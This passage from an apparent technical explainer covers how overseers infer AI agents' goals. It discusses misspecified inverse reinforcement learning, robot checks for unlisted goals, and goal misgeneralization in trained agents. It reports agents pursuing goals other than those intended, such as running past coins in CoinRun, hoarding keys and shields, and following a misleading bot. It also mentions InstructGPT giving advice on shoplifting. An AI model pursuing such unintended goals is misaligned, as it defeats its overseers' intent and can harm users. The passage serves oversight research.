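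A wrong β does no harm here because every reward function is a candidate. Halving β just doubles the inferred rewards, which changes their units but not the goal. In the lamp example, lowering the assumed reliability hid a warning sign, but there the true goal was missing from the list of candidates.

None of the three models tolerates an error about how the world responds to actions, or about the agent's *discount factor*, the number by which it multiplies a reward for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 100 that is one step away counts as 90. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that however small the error in the discount factor, the inferred reward function can be as far from the true one as an unrelated reward function would be. That distance is about 0.5 on a scale from 0, where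 two reward functions rank all policies alike, to 1, where their rankings are opposite. In 2023, they had presumed that a slightly wrong discount factor would lead to a slightly wrong reward function.

They explain this with an agent that can go straight to its destination or stop at a middle room on the way. Suppose that going straight gives a reward of 0, entering the middle room gives −90, leaving it gives +100, and the agent's discount factor is 0.91. The detour is worth −90 + 91 = +1, so the agent prefers it. An overseer who assumes a discount factor of 0.89 calculates that these rewards would make the detour worth −90 + 89 = −1, so she rejects the true goal. The exact opposite goal, with +90 for entering and −100 for leaving, gives 90 − 89 = +1 and fits the behaviour. If she chose it, she would think the agent was accepting a larger loss later for a gain now, when it was actually accepting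 a loss now for a larger gain later. Other reward functions would also fit, such as a plain +1 for the detour, so she might not make this mistake, but the agent's behaviour doesn't rule it out.

A mistake about the world can be just as bad. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid on which an agent that tries to step right is equally likely to move straight right, slide diagonally up or slide diagonally down. Suppose one agent gains 1 from any move to the right, while another gains 2 from each diagonal slide and loses 1 from a straight step. Trying to step right earns both an average of 1, and they behave identically on the slippery grid. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first agent would gain 1 by stepping right and the second would lose 1. An overseer who wrongly thinks the floor was dry therefore can't tell which way the agent would want to go on it.

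Small errors in the behaviour can also mislead. Suppose a mouse with a β of 1 barely likes cheese, with rewards of +0.01 for getting it and −0.01 for not getting it. It moves towards the cheese 50.5% of the time, and a mouse with the opposite taste does so 49.5% of the time. Telling them apart with 95% reliability would take about 27,000 moves. Considering only reward functions with large rewards doesn't solve this, because the large rewards may affect no choices while a tiny preference in the same function does.

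These theorems concern the worst case, so they rule out guarantees but don't show how often a typical overseer would go badly wrong. Skalse and Abate suggest that a shorter list of candidate reward functions might remove some of the troublesome pairs. For example, if the agent gets reward from only one kind of event, a wrong discount factor may do no harm. But they point out that this works only if the true reward function is on the shorter list. An overseer who lists fewer goals to reduce the ambiguity therefore risks leaving out the right one.

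### How a wrong agent model and a missing goal imitate each other

An overseer may misjudge an agent's goal because her model of how it acts is wrong or because her list of candidates lacks that goal. She should respond to a wrong model by finding out what the agent can do, what it knows and how it plans, and to an incomplete list by thinking of more goals. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behaviour alone can always support either diagnosis.

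Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who keeps forgetting their login passwords and resetting them. A program that doesn't allow for this kind of forgetting might infer that the person intends to keep resetting their passwords. An overseer who sees that no listed goal explains the resets could make the same mistake by adding "wants to reset passwords" to her list. The new goal would fit the behaviour very well, so she would be confident in a wrong answer. The error comes from failing to allow for forgetting, and adding goals to the list doesn't correct it.

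Mistakes about actions have similar effects. If an observer wrongly thinks an agent can do something, she may infer that it strongly wants not to do it. Steinhardt and Evans also imagine a video of a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks him. Software that labels every movement as a choice would count the blow as evidence of what he values. Similarly, a person might take a drug that is widely known not to work because they believe it works, because they picked up the wrong pill, or because they want the side effects. An ordinary wish to get better is enough to explain the first two cases, and only the third requires a goal that an overseer might have left off her list.

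Long-term plans are hard to recognise partly because the records are incomplete. A website may log a student reading course notes every evening but have no record of the exam or the internship that followed, so the reading looks like a hobby. Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable to expect that an observer who understood the student's real goal would better predict details such as which notes they read, but they would not rely on it. People once expected language models built on grammar to beat models that used only sequences of words, but the simpler models predicted text better.

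A missing goal can also look like a wrong agent model. Suppose the overseer decides that the lamp-following agent wants the exit but believes the exit is wherever the lamp is. This explains all its choices with a goal already on her list. She could test this by letting the agent see that the room with the lamp has no exit. An agent that wanted the exit should then stop following the lamp, unless it is also bad at learning from experience, so she would have to assume something about how well it learns too.

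*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that when an agent doesn't act as the model assumes, the inferred reward function is still well defined but may not be the agent's own. The calculation may therefore not reveal that the assumption is wrong.

### What behaviour can still reveal

Other work has shown how much an overseer can learn if her model of the agent is right. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a standard type of noisy agent in a single environment, two kinds of ambiguity remain. One concerns rewards for things that never happen. The other is *potential shaping*, which adds a bonus for entering a state and a penalty for leaving it, set so that the two cancel after discounting. They stop cancelling if the discount factor changes, which is why a small error in it can do so much damage. *A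 Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that richer data of the same kind doesn't remove this second ambiguity. But if the overseer knows that rewards depend only on the state, and the environment meets a certain condition, only an added constant remains unknown.

An overseer who mainly wants predictions may not need the exact reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that if the observed environments differ in the right way, the inferred reward function will work in new environments even though it isn't fully determined. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) also aims for less than exact recovery. Watching one fixed pair of policies in a game can make exact recovery impossible, so the method looks for a reward function under which a player would respond to its opponent in roughly the same way.

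Bellot and colleagues worked out when an overseer who knows what an agent is trying to maximise can at least rule out some of its choices in a new situation. Ruling out choices is easier if the conditions she plans to impose were already common in the record. For their medical AI, the record is consistent with the AI estimating treatment B's success rate to be anywhere from 40 percentage points below A's to 80 points above it.

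Inferring beliefs can be much easier when the overseer can choose the goals. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel showing that, if an agent can pursue many different goals with several steps, an algorithm can extract the agent's picture of how its environment works from its policy alone. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so quadrupling the steps halves it, and this holds even for agents that usually fail. An overseer trying to discover an agent's goal has a harder task, because she starts out knowing neither its goal nor its beliefs.

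For language models, *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) proposes reporting the ambiguity. Its method compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model and calculates a posterior over many reward functions. The spread of the posterior measures how many different reward functions still fit. Reporting this spread is more honest than reporting only the best-fitting reward function, but it covers only the reward functions that the method considers.

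## Robots that notice when no listed goal fits

A posterior compares the listed goals with each other, so on its own it cannot show that all of them fit badly. Roboticists at the University of California, Berkeley, built a check that can detect this and tested it on a robot arm that carries cups. In their experiments, the robot infers a person's goal instead of a person inferring the machine's, but the inference problem is the same.

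Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, give an example of what can go wrong without the check. A woman pushes a robot arm away because it is carrying a cup too close to her. The robot doesn't measure distance from people, but it does measure height above the table, and her push happens to lower the arm a little. The robot misses her actual goal and wrongly infers that she wants the cup lower, so it carries the cup closer to the table from then on.

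### Reliability as a second unknown

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the method to full demonstrations, in which a person takes hold of the arm and guides the cup from a shelf to the table. The robot measures three features of the path: how fast the arm moved, how far it was from the table, and how close it came to a laptop. A candidate goal θ is a set of three weights, which give the cost of each feature. The likelihood of a path x is the noisy-rational model again, with costs in place of rewards:

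P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β × cost of x under θ) ÷ [ sum of exp(−β × cost of x′ under θ) over all paths x′ ]

Nobody can add up every possible path, so the researchers used a sample of 1,500.

Earlier methods usually fixed β in advance. Bobu and colleagues treated it as a second unknown and calculated a joint posterior for each combination of goal and β:

P(θ, β | x) ∝ P(x | θ, β) × P(θ, β)

They allowed 19 goals and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, which makes 171 combinations, all equally probable at the start.

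The values of β are meaningful only if the goal vectors have a fixed length. Weights of (0, 2, 0) with a β of 5 predict exactly the same behaviour as weights of (0, 1, 0) with a β of 10. If the weights could be any size, a low β might mean that the goal fits badly, or only that its weights are large. The researchers therefore scaled every set of weights so that their squares add up to one.

After a demonstration, the robot finds the most probable β for each goal. If all of these values are below a threshold, the robot gives a warning. It can then stop and ask the person what they want, or ignore the input and carry on. In the lamp example, this rule would have produced a warning if the overseer had set her threshold above the lowered reliability of 0.6.

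### Three ways to carry a cup

In the simplest case, a computer generated the ideal path for keeping the cup close to the table, which is a listed goal. The path drops at once to just above the tabletop and stays there. The posterior put most of its weight on the right goal paired with the highest available β.

A person then guided the arm by hand with the same aim. The right goal was still the most probable, but with a lower β, and the probability was spread more widely over the other combinations. People don't move a robot arm perfectly, so this is what we should normally see when a person's goal is on the list.

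In the last case, the computer generated the ideal path for keeping the cup away from the person's body, a goal that was not on the list. This time the posterior spread almost evenly over all 19 listed goals, at the lowest values of β. Although the path was ideal for its real goal, it looked close to random under every listed one.

The even spread is useful in itself because it leaves the robot about as unsure of the goal as it was before, rather than confident in the least bad fit.

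### When people gave the demonstrations

The researchers then asked 12 people to guide the arm. When people were told to avoid the laptop, a listed goal, the robot inferred the right goal with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they were told to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not a listed goal, no listed goal explained their movements well, and pooling all 12 demonstrations made low values of β even more probable.

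The check did worse when people started from a different position. They were again keeping the cup away from their bodies, but some of their paths also stayed well clear of the laptop. From one of these paths, the robot inferred "avoid the laptop" with a high β, so the check failed to detect that the real goal was not listed. Other people took a shorter path that ignored the laptop, and the robot correctly found that no listed goal explained it. With all 12 demonstrations pooled, β stayed low, although "avoid the laptop" was slightly ahead of the other listed goals. This result depended on people taking different paths. If everyone had gone around the laptop, more demonstrations would have strengthened the mistake.

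The check can also misjudge a goal that is on the list. When people were asked to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the robot's definition of that goal required lowering it immediately. A single demonstration did not clearly identify any one goal, though the 12 demonstrations together identified the right one with a reasonably high β. An overseer who gets a low β may therefore have the right goal on her list but define it differently from the agent.

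### Learning from a push

A robot that learns from pushes has to respond while it is moving, which leaves no time to calculate a whole grid of probabilities. Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut that compares the push with the smallest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount:

β̂ = k ÷ [ 2λ × ( |u|² − |u*|² ) ]

Here β̂ is the estimate of β, u is the actual push, u* is the smallest sufficient push, and k and λ are constants. Suppose the robot's only feature is height above the table, and a woman pushes the arm with a strength of 4 sideways and 3 downwards. A person who wanted the arm lower would probably not push it sideways so hard. Her push has a total strength of 5, but a push of 3 straight down would have lowered the arm just as far. The difference between the squares is 25 − 9 = 16. If she had pushed 1 sideways and 3 downwards, the difference would have been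 10 − 9 = 1, and β̂ would have been 16 times as high.

To find out which values of β̂ count as low, the researchers told 12 more people what to correct and recorded their pushes. They then varied which features were on the robot's list. For the same push, β̂ was significantly higher when the list included the feature the person meant to correct (p = 0.0017). From these recordings, the robot can estimate the probability that a listed feature explains a new push, and it learns less from the push when this probability is low.

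The main user study had 12 participants, ten of them with technical backgrounds. Each corrected the arm in four tasks, using both the new method and a standard one with a fixed β, without knowing how either worked. The arm carried the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. In one task of each pair, the robot's list lacked the feature that needed correcting. The researchers showed participants the path to teach, so the right answer was known.

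They measured regret, the distance between the features of the robot's path and those of the ideal path. They also measured the total change in the robot's weights during learning, since a large total suggests the estimate was swinging back and forth.

| Measure | Feature on the list | Feature missing from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with the check (p = 0.001) |
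| Distance travelled by the weights | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Shorter with the check (p = 0.0025) |

In a survey, participants also reported less unintended learning with the check, including less need to undo their own corrections (p = 0.0046). They rated the two methods about equally on completing the task and understanding what they wanted.

The check reduced the harm from a missing feature and had no measurable downside when the list was complete. It did not teach the robot the missing feature, and it relied on recordings of people whose intentions the researchers already knew. An overseer would need similar records of agents with known goals to set her own threshold.

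### Why a longer list can silence the alarm

Bobu and colleagues suggest that their method's biggest limitation is that a wrong goal may explain the behaviour fairly well, so the robot mistakes a missing goal for slight noise. A longer list of goals makes this more likely. They allowed each of the three features a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1 before scaling, which gives 19 distinct goals. The same scheme would give 665 goals with six features and 58,025 with ten. Each extra goal might be the true one, but it might also be a wrong goal that fits by accident. If an overseer listed every possible reward function, at least one would always fit perfectly, so the robot could never conclude that no listed goal fits.

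The researchers propose collecting more, and more varied, data because a single wrong goal is less likely to explain all of it. The demonstrations that passed close to the laptop served this purpose. But the robot needed them because its initial inference was wrong, and nothing in the misleading demonstrations showed that it should ask for others.

They also acknowledge that a low β doesn't show whether a goal is missing or the model of how people act is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem predicts this ambiguity.

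### Acting on the alarm

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) gives an especially clear example of the difference between a goal's posterior probability and how well it fits the user's behaviour. A user steers a simulated robot arm with a keyboard, and the arm helps once it has inferred where the user wants to go. The researchers gave it two known destinations and a path that led to a third. The posterior for one of the known destinations quickly rose to 1, while β, which measures fit, stayed low for both. A robot that acted only on the posterior would have taken over completely and gone to the wrong place.

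The robot decides how much to help based on β. At a β of 4, the user keeps a quarter of the control, and at 1 or below the user keeps all of it. The robot therefore left the user alone on the path to the unknown destination. It then asked for a few demonstrations, learned the new goal from them and added it to the list. On later attempts, β rose for the new goal and the robot began to help. The same procedure worked when the unlisted goal was to pour out the cup.

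In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) instead have the robot ask about the missing feature. When β is low, the robot requests *feature traces*. For example, the person might start with the arm above the laptop and move it away until the distance feels comfortable. The robot can assume that each position is farther from the laptop than the one before, so a trace of 39 positions provides 741 comparisons. Given as many traces as a standard method was given full demonstrations, the robot learned a reward function closer to the true one. In a simulated study, the features taught by 12 users were much better than random ones, but the researchers had told the users which features to teach. Someone who cares about something as vague as comfort may not know how to demonstrate it.

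*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* extends this idea to teaching every feature separately before demonstrating the task. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) reports better results from a method that combines several kinds of human input. With a simulated teacher, this method outperformed feature traces whenever a feature was missing, even though the robot using feature traces first received 10 extra demonstrations of each missing feature.

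All these robots have a cooperative teacher who knows the goal. An overseer can also ask an AI agent for a demonstration, but she can't assume it will reveal the goal she has missed.

### Asking a language model what is missing

A robot can also get suggestions from a language model. In Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, the model compares the robot's path with a person's, names a feature that might explain the difference and writes code to measure it. The robot then learns new weights and checks whether it can reproduce the demonstration. If it can't, the model suggests another feature. This worked well in simple simulated tasks, but the check compared the paths using the true features, which a robot in someone's kitchen would not know. The researchers say the ideal judge would be the user.

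A robot that only adds features can end up with many irrelevant ones. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) therefore lets a language model add features, remove them or make them more general. If a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model might add distance from the laptop as a feature, then broaden it to distance from all electronics. In seven navigation tests, scored from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best, this method averaged 0.99. A method that only added features averaged 0.75, and one that started with an exhaustive list and removed what seemed irrelevant averaged 0.76. A longer list was not enough, partly because some tests required a broader feature. However, the method depends on the language model's common sense and breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences, which are also the goals an overseer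 is most likely to leave out.

Two other recent methods improve the questions a robot asks about features already on its list. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give each feature its own β. If a person's demonstrations pass the laptop at very different distances, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The robot says which feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with 12 people and a real arm, the requested demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a 0-to-1 scale, while unguided ones made it worse by 0.018. The advantage came largely from the robot's information about what people had been focusing on, since the difference was no longer significant when the researchers assumed the same focus in every condition.

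*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two paths. In simulation, its method beat the standard one by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. Both methods start from a given set of features and use a language model to screen out irrelevant ones. In the earlier study, the researchers told the model to reject a feature if its importance was unclear. This spares the user pointless questions, but it could also leave an unusual preference off the list of goals.

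Some robots now generate candidate goals as they go. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that keeps an open-ended posterior over goals and asks the person a question when the expected information is worth the interruption. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses large pretrained models to infer goals, such as "open the oven", that can change during the task. These robots don't need a complete list of goals in advance, but they can't consider a goal that their models don't generate.

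## Game-playing agents that learned a different goal

Researchers who train an agent by reinforcement learning choose its reward, but they still have to infer its goal, because the agent may have learned a different goal that earned the same reward during training. If the agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues that other goal, this is called *goal misgeneralization*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations.

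Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put coins in random places, the agent generally ignored them and ran to the end, still dodging the enemies and obstacles.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the *training-compatible goal set* as every reward function under which each of the agent's actions in training was the best one available. An overseer of the CoinRun agent would have to consider this set, which includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level. This is another case of experimental ambiguity, since the two kinds of reward differ only in levels that the agent never saw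 in training.

### Moving right or finding the wall

Langosco and colleagues thought that the agent had learned to move right. They acknowledged that other goals, such as reaching a tall wall, could also explain its behaviour, because every training level had ended at such a wall. So they built levels in which the agent could walk through the end wall. An agent with the goal of reaching the wall should stop there or come back to it. This agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time.

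But the researchers found some evidence inside the network that the wall was the agent's goal. The network had two parts: an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and having a coin in view made no noticeable difference. When the agent went through the wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached it, but the agent kept walking.

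An overseer would have concluded from the critic's estimates that the agent wanted to reach the wall, but from watching it play that it wanted to go right. The actor is the better guide to the agent's next move because it chooses the moves. But the critic's estimates help steer any further training, so an overseer should consider them too.

The wall test compared only two candidate goals. An agent trying to get as far as possible from the start would also walk through the wall, because every level started on the left. Starting the agent at the right-hand end would distinguish this goal from "move right". Langosco and colleagues didn't need to make this distinction, because they only wanted to show that the agent had some plausible goal other than the coin. But an overseer who has to predict what the agent will do in a new kind of level needs to know which goal it has.

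### Colour, shape or something else

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, so it had to choose between the colour and the shape of its old target. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The obvious conclusion is that it had learned to look for yellow things.

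Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to test this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They noticed that the original agent saw a shrunken image of the maze, in which the line disappeared about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. The 89% is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent couldn't choose the line when it wasn't visible.

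The researchers then built small mazes in which both objects were always visible. Most agents trained there still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, as if shape had been their goal all along.

The explanation lies largely in how computers store colour. An image reaches the agent as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line by relying mainly on either the red grid or the green one. Which one it relies on is arbitrary and can change with the random seed, the number that determines the network's starting weights and its training levels. An agent that relies on the green grid can easily detect a yellow gem but not a red line. In mazes with a black background, agents' preference for a green line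 over a red one accounted for 56% of the variation in their preference for the yellow gem over the red line.

The list of candidate goals had only colour and shape, so it did not include "look for green". The original test's explanation, a preference for yellow, is fairly close but leads to some wrong predictions. An overseer who believed that these agents wanted yellow things, for example, would expect them to choose a yellow gem over a green line, and she would be wrong about many of them.

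The colour grids don't explain all of the agents' behaviour either. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about both colour and shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to find a red line, which appears in only one grid, and expected this to prevent goal misgeneralization. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, these agents split about evenly, and the researchers could not explain why.

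Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The training runs differed only in their random seeds. If an overseer had based her list of candidate goals on a few typical agents, she would probably have left out this agent's goal.

### Agents with more than one goal

A list of single goals can also mislead, because an agent may have more than one. In Langosco and colleagues' keys-and-chests game, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, but only opening chests earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could use every key. In the tests there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the corner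 of the screen, where the keys it already had were displayed. The researchers describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues made a similar game with apples, shields and monsters. An apple earns a point and colliding with a monster loses one, unless the agent has a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The researchers trained one agent only on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields after they were no longer useful. It collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on the longer games. Shah and colleagues place its goal somewhere between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters".

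The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* lists other goals that might have worked about as well in the short games, such as collecting exactly five shields and then going for apples. The longer games provide evidence against that goal, because the agent collected far more shields than it needed. The post suggests that training tends to produce the simplest goal that works, but this had not been tested.

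Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) found in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and that their choice between them was often inexplicable. They suggest that subtle features of the environment may determine which goal an agent pursues.

An overseer can become far too confident about what such an agent wants. Suppose it goes for the gem in 60 mazes and the line in 40, and she considers only "wants the gem" and "wants the line". If she assumes that an agent picks its favourite 80% of the time, each extra choice of the gem multiplies the odds of "wants the gem" by 4. The 20 extra choices then favour "wants the gem" by about a trillion to one, even though the agent chose the line 40% of the time.

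One solution is to give each object a score instead of choosing a single goal. In Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, the probability that an agent prefers object A to object B is:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ [ 1 + exp(score of B − score of A) ]

For the agent that chose the gem 60% of the time, the scores of the gem and the line would differ by only about 0.4.

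Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Most first learned to find one object and were then trained on another. The researchers tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first, if either. They fitted the scores to the results from three quarters of the pairs. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

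The agents often still valued the colour or shape of their first target after the second stage, even if the second target didn't share it. An overseer who listed only the latest training goal would have missed this. Training on one colour or shape could also change how much an agent valued another. Overall, shape mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had found. The shapes may have been easier to see, since each square of the maze was up to 16 pixels wide, compared with two or three pixels in the largest of the earlier mazes.

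Brown and Young also tried to predict agents' preferences from their training history alone. Their model used the same 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting object in the maze. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two stages fairly well. A model like this could help an overseer decide which goals to list before watching the agent. However, Brown and Young trained each agent only once, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that a different random seed could have changed some of the preferences.

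### How easily it happens

It is hard to say how common goal misgeneralization is. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce it. The monster game also needed a fair amount of adjustment. At first the agent learned to run around the monsters instead of picking up shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. Some of their other ideas never worked. For example, they thought a language model that summarised news articles might learn to value stating facts, and would then invent some when it summarised essays that had none. The model sometimes made up facts, but mostly it behaved strangely and didn't seem to be competently pursuing a wrong goal.

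Other examples took much less effort to produce. The researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which the model asked for the values of two unknown variables and then worked out a sum. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, it asked questions like "What's 6?" before answering. It seemed to have learned to always ask a question first.

Shah and colleagues also found a case in an agent that another team had trained. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and it learned to follow an expert that knew it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the bot even though it could see its score falling throughout, and it did much worse than it would have by moving at random.

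In some cases it isn't clear that the AI learned the wrong goal. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative even when the answer could cause harm, because its training included few harmful questions. But the people who rated its answers in training had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded this advice, in which case the model was doing what it was trained to do. An overseer can't tell which explanation is right from the advice alone, because that depends on how the raters would have scored a refusal.

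### Distinguishing a wrong goal from no goal

An agent that fails a test may have the wrong goal, or it may simply be lost. To distinguish these, Langosco and colleagues compare two kinds of explanation for the path it took. One is that the agent was pursuing some goal. The other is that it was a *device*, which follows fixed rules without pursuing anything. They calculate how probable the path is under each explanation, averaged over a list of goals or a list of devices:

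P(path | agent) = sum over all goals g of P(path | g) × P(g)

P(path | device) = sum over all devices d of P(path | d) × P(d)

These weighted averages are called mixtures. Under this definition, goal misgeneralization has occurred if the agent earns little reward in the test and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture.

They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid, using paths generated with simple rules. The list of goals contained every square the agent could reach, all equally probable. They assumed that an agent takes the best move towards its goal with probability 1 − ε and otherwise moves at random, and averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1. A device could detect only the kind of square in front of it and had a fixed response to each kind. In the table, misfit is the negative logarithm of the path's probability, so a lower number means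 a better explanation.

| Behaviour | Misfit as an agent | Misfit as a device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the usual goal, which hasn't moved | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old location after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a path it has memorised | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Finds the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

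The method correctly classified going to the old location as goal-directed and wandering as not goal-directed. But it had a great advantage, because the list of candidate goals was bound to include the old location.

Suppose the agent takes ten moves to reach a square, with only one best move at each step. If that square is on the list of candidate goals, it gives the path a probability of about 0.12. If we remove it, a square one step further along would explain all ten moves equally well. If there is nothing beyond the target, the square just before it explains nine of the ten moves and gives the path a probability of about 0.004, which is 30 times lower but still about 4,000 times higher than the probability under random moves. The method would therefore probably still classify the agent as goal-directed. This would be a false confirmation, but a minor one, because the overseer would be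 wrong about the target by only one square.

A much shorter list could do more harm. Suppose it contains only the intended goal, and each of the agent's ten moves takes it further from that goal. The intended goal would give each move the lowest probability that any explanation can, and the whole path a probability of about 1 in 11 million. Every device would explain the path at least as well, so an overseer using the method would conclude that the agent was a device and think it had lost its way, when it was competently heading somewhere else.

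The grid's list of candidate goals worked because any missing square had close neighbours that could stand in for it. CoinRun has no such ready-made list, and Langosco and colleagues say it is generally hard to choose sensible prior probabilities for goals. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical as the environment grows, and they did not use it on the agents they had trained.

### When adding goals can only raise the score

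Adding goals to a mixture leaves each one a smaller share of the prior. A goal that gives the path a probability of 0.12 adds 0.012 to a mixture of ten equally weighted goals, but only 0.00012 to a mixture of a thousand. If the other goals give the path a low probability, a long enough list could make a purposeful agent look like a device.

MacDermott and colleagues' goal-directedness score, which compares a goal's predictions with random guessing, has the opposite property. For a single goal, it uses the most favourable value of β, and for a whole class of goals, it takes the highest score of any of them:

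score(class) = maximum of score(g) over all goals g in the class

Adding a goal to the class cannot lower this maximum, so a larger class makes the overseer less likely to miss an agent's purposefulness. But it has the same drawback as a robot's longer list of goals. A high score shows that some goal in the class predicts the agent's actions well, not that the agent has that goal.

MacDermott and colleagues demonstrated this in CliffWorld, a small grid where an agent must reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. They enlarged the goal area in stages and computed the best policy for it each time, so they knew the true goal. As the area grew, the score for the true goal fell, because a large area is easier to reach by accident. But the score for a wide class of goals stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the area, so its behaviour fitted a narrower goal in which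 only those nearest squares counted. An overseer who accepted the best-fitting goal would have concluded that the agent cared about only a few of the squares it was meant to reach.

If the class is rich enough to include goals about the agent's own actions, any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, since its goal could be to do exactly what it does. An overseer would therefore learn little from a language model's score if the goals were about the text it writes. MacDermott and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the agent's actions out of the goals. In CliffWorld, they considered only goals about which squares the agent was in. When they made the agent's actions more random, its score fell towards zero even for the wide class, so that class did not make all behaviour look goal-directed.

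The score can also be misleadingly low if the agent is pursuing a goal that nobody thought to measure. It also depends on the situations in which the overseer watches the agent. In CoinRun's training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" would score about the same. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that overseers may be able to separate true goals from accidental ones by changing the environment and checking which goals still predict the agent's behaviour, but they leave this for future work.

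### Searching for revealing levels

Varying the environment during training can prevent the wrong goal from forming. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the CoinRun agent went for the coin much more reliably. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and got a similar improvement by placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each level. But a little variety isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear in a region around the corner instead, the agent still tended to go to the corner unless the region was quite large.

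In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues used three maze games to vary the share of *distinguishing levels*, in which the wrong goal leads to worse results than the right one. In two of the games, including a version of keys and chests, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, about 1% was enough. The 2% that worked for CoinRun may therefore not be enough in other games.

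This happens because ordinary training rewards average performance. If the cheese is in the corner in 99% of levels, an agent that always goes to the corner gets the full reward in those levels and loses at most 1% of the total possible reward. Training that stops within 1% of the best result may never correct this behaviour.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead use training methods that look for levels with high *regret*:

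regret = best possible average reward on a level − the agent's average reward on it

An agent that goes to the corner has no regret if the cheese is there. If the cheese is somewhere else, its regret is high, so the method gives it more levels like that one. The researchers proved that if training gets the highest regret close to the lowest achievable value, the agent cannot have a seriously wrong goal in any level the method can choose.

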